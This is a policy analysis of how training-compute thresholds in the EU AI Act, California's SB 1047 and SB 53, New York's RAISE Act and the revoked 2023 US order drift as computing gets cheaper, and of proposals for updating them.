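Newer models do not always use more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how laboratories put a lot of compute into experiments with training methods before they commit to a very large run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A developer that concludes larger training runs bring little improvement may instead spend its money on something a training threshold does not measure.

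Leading companies also publish too little about their 2026 models for outsiders to tell whether the largest training runs are still growing as fast as before. In September 2026, Epoch's summary still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers may have slowed down, or they may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute.

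Even the older figures are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 models on its list as high-precision estimates and calls 10 speculative. For some models, it estimates compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch warns that a speculative figure can be 30 times too high or too low. Several models on the list are within 20 percent of the EU threshold, so an ordinary error could put them on the wrong side of it. A regulator that can demand the developer's own records can determine a model's training compute much more easily.

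The thresholds also leave out the compute that developers use to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to this compute. It has mattered more since reasoning models arrived, because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Some of that gain comes from extra training, but developers can now also get better answers by using more compute when they run a model.

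### Who crosses the threshold

Drift in compute thresholds has so far affected companies, whereas the older thresholds spread to shopkeepers and pensioners. All 33 models on Epoch's list came from firms. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the European Commission asked companies in late August 2026 for information about their safety and security measures, and that by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, some of them Chinese. The Commission did not name the companies, and receiving a request does not prove that a company has trained a model above the threshold. But 30 is well above the 12 developers on Epoch's list, which fits Clark's prediction.

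The next companies to cross a threshold are likely to be smaller ones that can afford a few million dollars for a training run but have no large safety team. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that compute thresholds spare developers with few resources, since compute costs money, but this advantage shrinks as the price of compute falls.

Private individuals are still far from the threshold. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, 10²⁵ operations will cost about $70,000 in 2036 and fall to $10,000 in about 2041. Individuals and small firms could come under the rules much sooner by modifying someone else's large model, if regulators treat the modified version as a new model.

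## Compute thresholds in law and how they can be changed

A law with a fixed compute threshold can keep up with larger training runs only if someone with the power to change the number does so. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new Act. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, and the legislature would have to pass it. Neither threshold adjusts automatically, and both appear unchanged since they were set. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have adjusted one of its numbers every year for inflation, but the governor vetoed it.

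| Instrument | Compute threshold | Second condition | How the numbers can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | none | Commerce Secretary could update them | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly inflation adjustment of the dollar amount; a state board could update the scope | Vetoed |
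| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Legislature, with yearly advice | In force; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | none, but developers can contest the result | European Commission, by delegated act | In force; no change found |

### The US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Both numbers were provisional, because the order directed the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly.

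The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the department never used its power to update the threshold. An executive order is easy to adjust but also easy for the next president to revoke. In California, SB 1047 and SB 53 both adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶.

### SB 1047 and its indexed dollar amount

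The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training and to be able to shut a model down completely. The June 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud computing prices at the time of training. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California consumer prices, but the bill had no similar adjustment for the compute threshold.

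Falling computing prices would have changed this test much more than the inflation clause, which would have raised the dollar amount by only $3 million after a year of 3 percent inflation. By Clark's method, without his allowance for failed attempts, 10²⁶ operations cost about $69 million in 2024, so $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10²⁶. If prices have fallen as estimated in the previous section, $100 million now pays for about 3.9 × 10²⁶. A developer could have trained a model with almost four times the threshold compute and stayed outside the law.

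The June amendment, which made the rule cover only larger and larger training runs over time, also removed a clause that would have extended it to smaller ones. The clause covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if the developer had used less compute. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch cites, the clause would have lowered the effective threshold to between 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations by 2026.

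The June text also had a relative threshold for modified models. If a company trained an existing model further, using more than 25 percent of the original's training compute, the result counted as a new model instead of a derivative. The threshold would have risen with the size of the original, so it would not have needed updating as models grew.

The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update the law's scope by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. He wrote that any effective framework must "keep pace with the technology itself".

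### Who SB 53 covers

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the wording published by the California Department of Technology, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it, so a company can become one before its model exists. The definition seems to exclude companies that make small changes to other people's models. If a company adds 10²⁵ operations to an open model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶, the resulting model is above the threshold, but the company itself has used only a tenth of the required compute.

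Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basic information such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report the incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

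The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally.

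Because the second condition is revenue, it can exclude a well-funded company. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run of 10²⁷ operations and have sales of $200 million. It would have to publish the short report but not a risk framework, while a much smaller AI company owned by a large corporation would have to publish both if it trained a model just above 10²⁶.

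The definition has no inflation clause, so the $500 million figure stays the same until the legislature changes it. Legislators raised it from $100 million while the bill was going through. At 3 percent inflation, it would take about 54 years for $500 million to fall to a real value of $100 million, so that one amendment changed the threshold's real value more than decades without indexing would. Inflation will also matter less here than it did for the older thresholds, because a successful AI company's revenue can grow many times faster than prices.

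### From a power to a recommendation

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature removed this power and instead required the Department of Technology to make recommendations every year. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the change among several amendments made to address opponents' concerns. Other amendments on the list raised the revenue threshold, dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

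The department normally approves and oversees the state's own technology projects. Unlike FinCEN, it doesn't supply police forces or prosecutors with information, so it has less reason to favour a low threshold. But it can't change the threshold, even if it thinks the number is badly out of date.

The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, tells the department to consider whether and how three definitions should change. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The department must take five matters into account:

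- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules on catastrophic risk, aligning with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as California's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how far developers can tell before training or releasing a model whether the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
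- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favour compute over capability tests, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave. The Assembly committee nevertheless expected the department to be free to recommend definitions based on capabilities. The committee also noted that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. That supports a lower threshold, whereas the instruction to keep the definition at the frontier supports a higher one. The statute does not specify what the department should do when the two conflict.

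Bommasani and colleagues, whose report SB 53 was meant to implement, had recommended ways to update the numbers and to replace the measures altogether. An annual report can only propose such changes. The bill Newsom vetoed was better designed in this respect than SB 53, which he signed, because the vetoed bill's board could have made the changes by regulation.

The department invited public comment on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The register in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date every year until 2039, and a copy from August 2026 showed no report filed.

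California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so even if the first report recommends a new threshold, an ordinary bill would not put it into effect before January 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will by then be about 25 to 40 times as large as when legislators settled the text in September 2025. There is also little reason to rely on advice alone, since none of the SEC's reviews of the accredited investor amounts led to an increase.

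### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 also deal with frontier AI developers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a $100 million threshold for a developer's spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, as in California. Matching definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. But if California raises its threshold after the department's review, the two laws will cover different companies unless New York changes its law too.

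### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, though compute is not the only criterion. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

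The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act has a remedy for each. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can contest its classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. A mediocre model from a wasteful training run might qualify. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can consider the model's parameter count, dataset size, test results and how widely people use it, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. SB 53 has nothing similar, so in California a model just under 10²⁶ is outside the law even if it is unusually dangerous.

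The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but not rewrite. Article 51, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In practice the Commission decides what is necessary, so this is more a power than a duty. The two examples could justify opposite changes to the threshold, and California's department faces the same conflict.

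The EU also uses a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training exceeded that figure and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. At the prices estimated in the previous section, 10²³ operations cost about $40,000. A university group or a very small company can afford that, so drift is more likely to bring small organisations under these basic duties than under the systemic-risk rules. The figure comes from guidelines, so the Commission can change it more easily than the 10²⁵ in the Act.

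### The dispute over 10²⁵

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from a wider simplification of EU digital law. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

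The two governments had a commercial interest in a revision, since France's Mistral was probably just over the threshold. But Bengio does not advocate light regulation, and his support suggests that there were reasons for a revision besides sparing European firms. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10²⁶ would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The Commission could still designate individual models released from the presumption.

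In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. Unpredictable rules are difficult for developers, who plan large training runs many months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. But this is a stronger reason to announce changes early than to keep the threshold unchanged.

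The EU's amendments to the AI Act that summer did not settle the question. They took effect on 27 July and delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the Commission's AI Office, which enforces those duties, gave the Act's advisory forum a review of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a review could support a new threshold, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one.

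Like the US Treasury with its $10,000 threshold for cash reports, the Commission has the power to update an old number but has not used it so far. The comparison is a little harsh because the Commission has had this power for only about two years, but a compute threshold goes out of date much faster than a cash threshold.

### How many companies the Commission deals with

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Office can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

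The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is proportionally harshest for the smallest companies. A company with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined nine months of sales. Small developers will be the next to cross the threshold as computing prices fall.

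In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The Commission later confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office sent two sets of requests, and that the set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data. These companies had not published the required summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The copyright and training-data duties apply to all general-purpose models, so the number of recipients is not a count of companies above the 10²⁵ systemic-risk threshold, and many of them may be well below it.

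Arab48 linked the 30 companies to safety measures, but Mondaq's more detailed account weakens this apparent support for Clark's prediction about the EU's reach. The other set of requests did concern safety and security, but the Commission has not published a list of who received it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their extra duties.

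Epoch's list from mid-2025 still seems to be the best public guide to which developers have models above 10²⁵, though it includes some that may not offer their models in Europe. The Commission probably has a more accurate count, since developers must notify it when they cross the threshold. It could publish the total without naming any company, which would let outsiders judge whether 10²⁵ still picks out the most advanced models.

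## Ways to keep a compute threshold at the frontier

Training runs at the leading AI companies keep growing, so a compute threshold meant to cover only those companies has to rise. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger may have to fall, because better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute. Lawmakers have to choose between these aims before deciding how to update the number.

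### Should the threshold rise?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. However, no law that uses the figure raises it automatically. Belfield assumes that models will keep improving reliably as developers use more compute. New dangers would then appear first in the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford, and compliance would cost little compared with training. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved significantly.

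Transformer proposes raising the threshold in steps. A regulator would set it between the current generation of models and the next, and require tests for dangerous abilities in every model above it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold for the following generation. A worrying result would therefore keep the threshold in place, even if frontier models came to use more compute.

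Another, more practical reason to raise the threshold is that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If the threshold covers more companies every year, those people must divide their time among more companies and have less of it for the most advanced systems.

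On the other side, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list better algorithms as a reason to update a threshold. They would raise or remove it if society developed adequate protection, or if models of that size proved safe. They also note that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and suggest setting the threshold lower to leave a safety margin. With a 30-fold margin, a regulator worried about models as capable as those trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would set the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Openly released models may need an even lower threshold, because anyone can train them further and they can't be recalled.

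A mathematical model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, gives an idea of how fast small developers could catch up. It compares a leading developer, whose compute grows fivefold a year, with one who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. It measures performance by loss, which is the error a language model makes in predicting text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

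Here C is effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each doubling of C removes about 10 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each further doubling brings a smaller improvement. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply the small developer's effective compute by about 3.9 a year without any extra spending.

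The gap between the two developers first widens and then shrinks. With these numbers, it peaks a little over three years after the small developer's budget was enough to train a leading model, or about ten years after with an older estimate of the exponent. The same growth rates imply that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could match any of the leader's models about three and a half years later. If the leader's model was dangerous, a threshold that had risen with the frontier in the meantime would not cover the later model that matched it.

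The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models in a fixed, low price range had come close to the best models on a standard test, but when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing. The equation describes models that learn to imitate human text, and the researchers are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

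*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that governments face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold with the frontier, they regulate only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. If they keep it at 10²⁶, much of the industry will eventually come under government oversight. Ball concluded that governments should stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, though he would still accept them for reporting.

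The dilemma arises only if one threshold has to serve both aims. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing each threshold to fit the purpose of the rule, and Pistillo and colleagues describe systems with several thresholds and different duties at each. A government could raise its general threshold with the frontier, to learn about new abilities, and keep a fixed one for a specific known danger. The 2023 US order's lower threshold for biological models worked roughly this way. But regulators may struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model, and as computing gets cheaper a fixed threshold can become too low to be practical. Testing directly for a known danger is better than lowering a compute threshold indefinitely.

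One proposal would in fact lower the threshold automatically. It defines the number in "effective compute" at the efficiency of a chosen year, which Pistillo and colleagues liken to an inflation adjustment:

threshold in year t = original threshold / gᵗ

In this formula, g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If g is 2.8, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. There is no agreed way to measure g, and the formula ignores any improvement in society's defences. Other ways of updating the threshold mostly aim to keep it near the frontier.

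### A multiplier written into the law

The simplest design multiplies the threshold by a fixed amount each year:

threshold in year t = T₀ × mᵗ

largest run in year t = M₀ × gᵗ

T₀ is the threshold in the starting year, and M₀ is the largest training run that year. The legislature chooses m, the yearly multiplier. The variable g is now the actual growth of the largest run, which nobody knows in advance.

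Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, when the largest training run is about 5 × 10²⁶, and the law multiplies it by four every year. By 2028 it would be 6.4 × 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how many new models would exceed each kind of threshold in 2028. The counts assume 15 new models for each factor of ten in compute, which is close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Largest run in 2028 | Fixed at 10²⁶ | Multiplied by four a year | A tenth of the largest run |
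|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ | 24 | 0 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 32 | 5 | 15 |
| 4-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 38 | 10 | 15 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 42 | 15 | 15 |

If the frontier grows fivefold a year, the schedule works well and the threshold ends at about a tenth of the largest run. If the frontier only doubles each year, the threshold overtakes it during 2027 or early 2028, and from then on the law covers no new models because the legislature made a bad forecast three years earlier.

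A cautious multiplier is safer, because one that is too high can leave no models above the threshold, while one that is too low only brings in extra models. If the law only doubled the threshold each year, it would reach 8 × 10²⁶ in 2028. Even with fivefold growth at the frontier, about 28 new models would exceed it instead of 42, and the threshold could overtake the frontier only if the largest training run grew less than twofold a year.

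Tax indexing avoids the forecasting problem because it follows prices that statisticians have already measured. A compute schedule relies on a forecast, but the law could limit the error by capping the threshold at a set fraction of the largest training run known to the regulator. The cap would lower the threshold only if growth in compute slowed.

A schedule of increases lets developers see the threshold years ahead. But a legislature can suspend it, as British governments have done with income tax thresholds. Governments would be less tempted to freeze a compute threshold, because a tax freeze raises money and a compute freeze would mostly create work for the regulator. Developers would have more reason to lobby for faster increases than a government would have to stop them.

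### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold replaces the forecast with a measurement:

threshold = f × largest training run so far

When f is a tenth, the threshold follows the frontier at any growth rate, which is why the last column of the table never changes. In the 2025 example, the threshold would start at 5 × 10²⁵, half of California's current threshold, so adopting it would at first have widened the law's coverage.

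Somebody has to know the size of the largest run, which is difficult because companies often keep this figure secret. The largest publicly known run dates from July 2025. A regulator could require developers to report the figure. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, and that auditors receive usage reports from the biggest data centres. One version would send coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. These powers apply only within a regulator's jurisdiction, so if a Chinese company carried out the largest run, an American or European regulator might have only an outside estimate.

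Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the largest training run, since anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. A regulator could round the figure and announce it once a year without naming the company. That would give developers the notice they need before a long training run, but the figure would be out of date. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, a tenth of last year's largest run is a fiftieth of this year's, and about 25 new models would exceed the threshold instead of 15.

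A single unusual run could distort the rule. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the previous record was 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would rise tenfold, to 5 × 10²⁶, and rivals' models just below the old record would no longer be covered. The larger run might even have been a wasteful experiment. Using the third-largest run, or an average of the top five, would reduce this risk.

Disputes over how to count compute would also matter more under a relative threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed attempts, or the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The answer mainly affects the company doing the counting when the threshold is fixed, but under a relative threshold the leader's count would help determine which of its competitors the law covers.

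Another version measures the distance from the frontier in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best ones on a broad set of tests. This definition doesn't use training compute, so it can include a small model that performs unusually well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, under which a model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If progress slowed, hardly any new model would pass that test, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem for their own definition. They also warn that a specialised model can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

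Every frontier-relative rule can stop covering a model that is still dangerous, much as the higher merger threshold let many deals between competitors escape review. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI suggest a more careful way to exempt older models. A developer could apply after a model had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk, or once people had largely stopped using it. Reviewing applications takes more staff time than applying a formula, but each exemption would depend on facts about the model itself.

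### Updating by an agency

Legislatures can also let an agency change the threshold. The agency can use its judgment when the frontier slows, a training method changes or a dangerous ability appears in smaller models. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US Congress would have to grant this power very clearly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress could also let an agency put a new threshold into effect immediately and take public comments afterwards, which would save months.

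According to Weil and colleagues, three worries usually keep such powers out of legislation. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the expertise. Fixed review dates and clear procedures would help with the fear of sudden changes, and access to outside experts would help with the lack of expertise. To guard against overreach, they propose a purpose clause that limits future updates, for instance to models that lead their field when the update is made or that substantially increase a named risk.

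They warn that updating clauses disappear from bills unless someone fights for them, and say that the final draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 had none apart from its inflation adjustment. The claim about SB 1047 appears to be wrong, because Pistillo and colleagues quote a clause from the version the legislature passed that allowed a state body to update both compute thresholds. The general warning still fits SB 53, whose earlier versions included such a power.

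Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updates can solve the problem even if the agency is expert and quick. A new number is still a quantity of training compute, which is a weaker guide to a model's abilities if developers increasingly improve models by other means. This is a good reason to let the agency change the measure as well as the number, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

The history of older thresholds suggests a more ordinary failure, in which an agency has the power to update a number and doesn't use it. Treasury could have raised the cash report threshold at any time for half a century and never did, and the European Commission has not yet used its power to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Leaving a threshold alone requires no announcement or justification. The law could make keeping a threshold as much work as changing it by requiring the agency to publish a decision every year,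 with a modest automatic increase if it missed the deadline.

### Reviews that end in advice

California requires a yearly review but leaves any change to the legislature. There is some evidence that regular reviews are useful. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Every agency surveyed said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least sometimes. Improvements were more likely where the underlying science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to follow.

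This evidence is weaker for California than it first appears, because the agencies were judging their own reviews and the survey covered agency regulations, which an agency can generally amend itself. California's Department of Technology can only recommend an amendment. The SEC's reviews of the accredited investor test are even less encouraging, since the SEC could have changed the dollar amounts and did not.

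An advisory review could still make inaction more embarrassing. If the department published the number of models above the threshold each year, along with the number it thought the law should cover, legislators could see the gap. The department could also draft an amendment. But at fourfold annual growth, the threshold falls behind by another factor of four each year the legislature waits.

### Adding a cost or revenue test

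A two-part test can slow the spread of a compute rule without anyone changing the compute figure. If a model must exceed both T operations and a training cost of K dollars, the threshold in practice is

effective threshold = the larger of T and K / p

where p is the price of one operation. As computing gets cheaper, K buys more operations and the effective threshold rises.

A compute threshold set in dollars rises too slowly to stay at the frontier. Computation per dollar grows only about 1.5-fold a year, so SB 1047's $100 million would buy around 9 × 10²⁶ operations in late 2028. If the computation used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run in 2028 would be about 70 times that size.

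To stay at the frontier, the dollar threshold would have to grow as fast as developers' spending on their largest runs, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold of $100 million in 2025 would have to be about $4.3 billion in 2028. Adjusting it for consumer prices, at 3 percent a year, would raise it only to $109 million. The lack of indexing was the main cause of drift in the older cases, but indexing an AI cost threshold to consumer prices would make almost no difference.

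A revenue test, as in SB 53, spares companies that may not be able to afford the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to their models. Bommasani and colleagues caution against relying on general measures of company size, because a small developer can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Such measures can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Combining revenue with compute excludes that huge company unless it also trains a very large model, but still misses the small developer. The merger rules have a similar gap, because a start-up with one valuable drug and few assets can be bought without a report.

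A better second condition might resemble the 200-transaction count in the rule for payment platforms, which inflation does not erode. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a test of what the model can do. Weil and colleagues recommend using compute as an easy first filter, then capability tests to decide which models need closer attention. The tests would need updating as models learned to pass them, and they are useful only if developers and regulators trust them.

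### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models, rather than trying to identify dangerous models by their size. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount as an example, and say a law could count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with other tests.

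They argue in part that a training-compute threshold misses important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in late 2024, outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Dozens of such models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A company might also use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold. Under a company-based rule, the same duties would cover all of these models.

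Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company could let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A company-based law also wouldn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. It could require a report at regular intervals, and another before any major decision likely to increase the risk.

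A company might try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law could deal with this. Banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as a single business, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

They expect a company threshold to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible for the list of companies but less so for the dollar amount, which their sample wording does not adjust. A company that spent $100 million on AI in 2025 and increased its spending 3.5-fold a year, as fast as the cost of the largest training runs has grown, would pass $1 billion in less than two years. Inflation of 3 percent a year would take 78 years to produce the same tenfold increase. Total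 research spending may well grow more slowly than the cost of the largest run, but a fixed $1 billion threshold would still eventually cover companies that nobody considers leaders.

The Institute for Law & AI took the opposite position three months before the Carnegie paper. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to company-level ones "at present". They accept that models improve when they use more compute to answer a question, but note that with the same amount of that compute, a model with more training tends to do better. They also think the measurement problems are manageable, because most developers are so far above or below a threshold that the exact counting method won't affect whether they cross it. That argument is reasonable for now, but it is weaker for developers close to the threshold, and there will be more of them as computing gets cheaper.

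The more serious objection is that a spending threshold would miss dangerous models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier gained highly dangerous abilities, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They still think regulating the largest companies would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would bring new risks of their own. Their proposal is therefore a way to watch the frontier, and cheap models would still require some other protection.

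They also describe a compromise in which the law would cover a whole company once it trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The law's duties could then cover security and internal use as well as models. But the compute figure would still fall behind the frontier as it does now, and crossing it would have larger consequences for each company.

### Which comparisons come from the AI debate

Writers on AI policy already cite older thresholds, but seldom to study drift. Bommasani and colleagues cite bank supervision and a $500,000 revenue threshold in federal labour law to show how a threshold can spare small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of banks to argue for regulating companies. Pistillo and colleagues come closest to studying drift when they compare effective compute to inflation adjustments. They also report proposals to monitor computing below the threshold for signs of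 "structuring", the term US law uses for splitting cash deposits.

These writers do not make the comparisons with Treasury's unused power, the British freeze and the mergers that escaped review. The comparisons are based on a similarity in how the rules work, and they are not evidence about how AI companies or regulators will behave.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball points out a difference between banks and AI developers that affects all of these methods. A bank wants to grow even if growth brings closer supervision, but compute is a cost, so a developer already wants to use less of it and a threshold adds another reason. Ball used this as an argument against compute thresholds, but it also applies in part to his later proposal, because research spending is a cost too. In both cases, a company that cuts spending to avoid being covered by the law risks falling behind its competitors,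 so the incentive is probably strongest for developers just above the threshold and weakest for those at the frontier.
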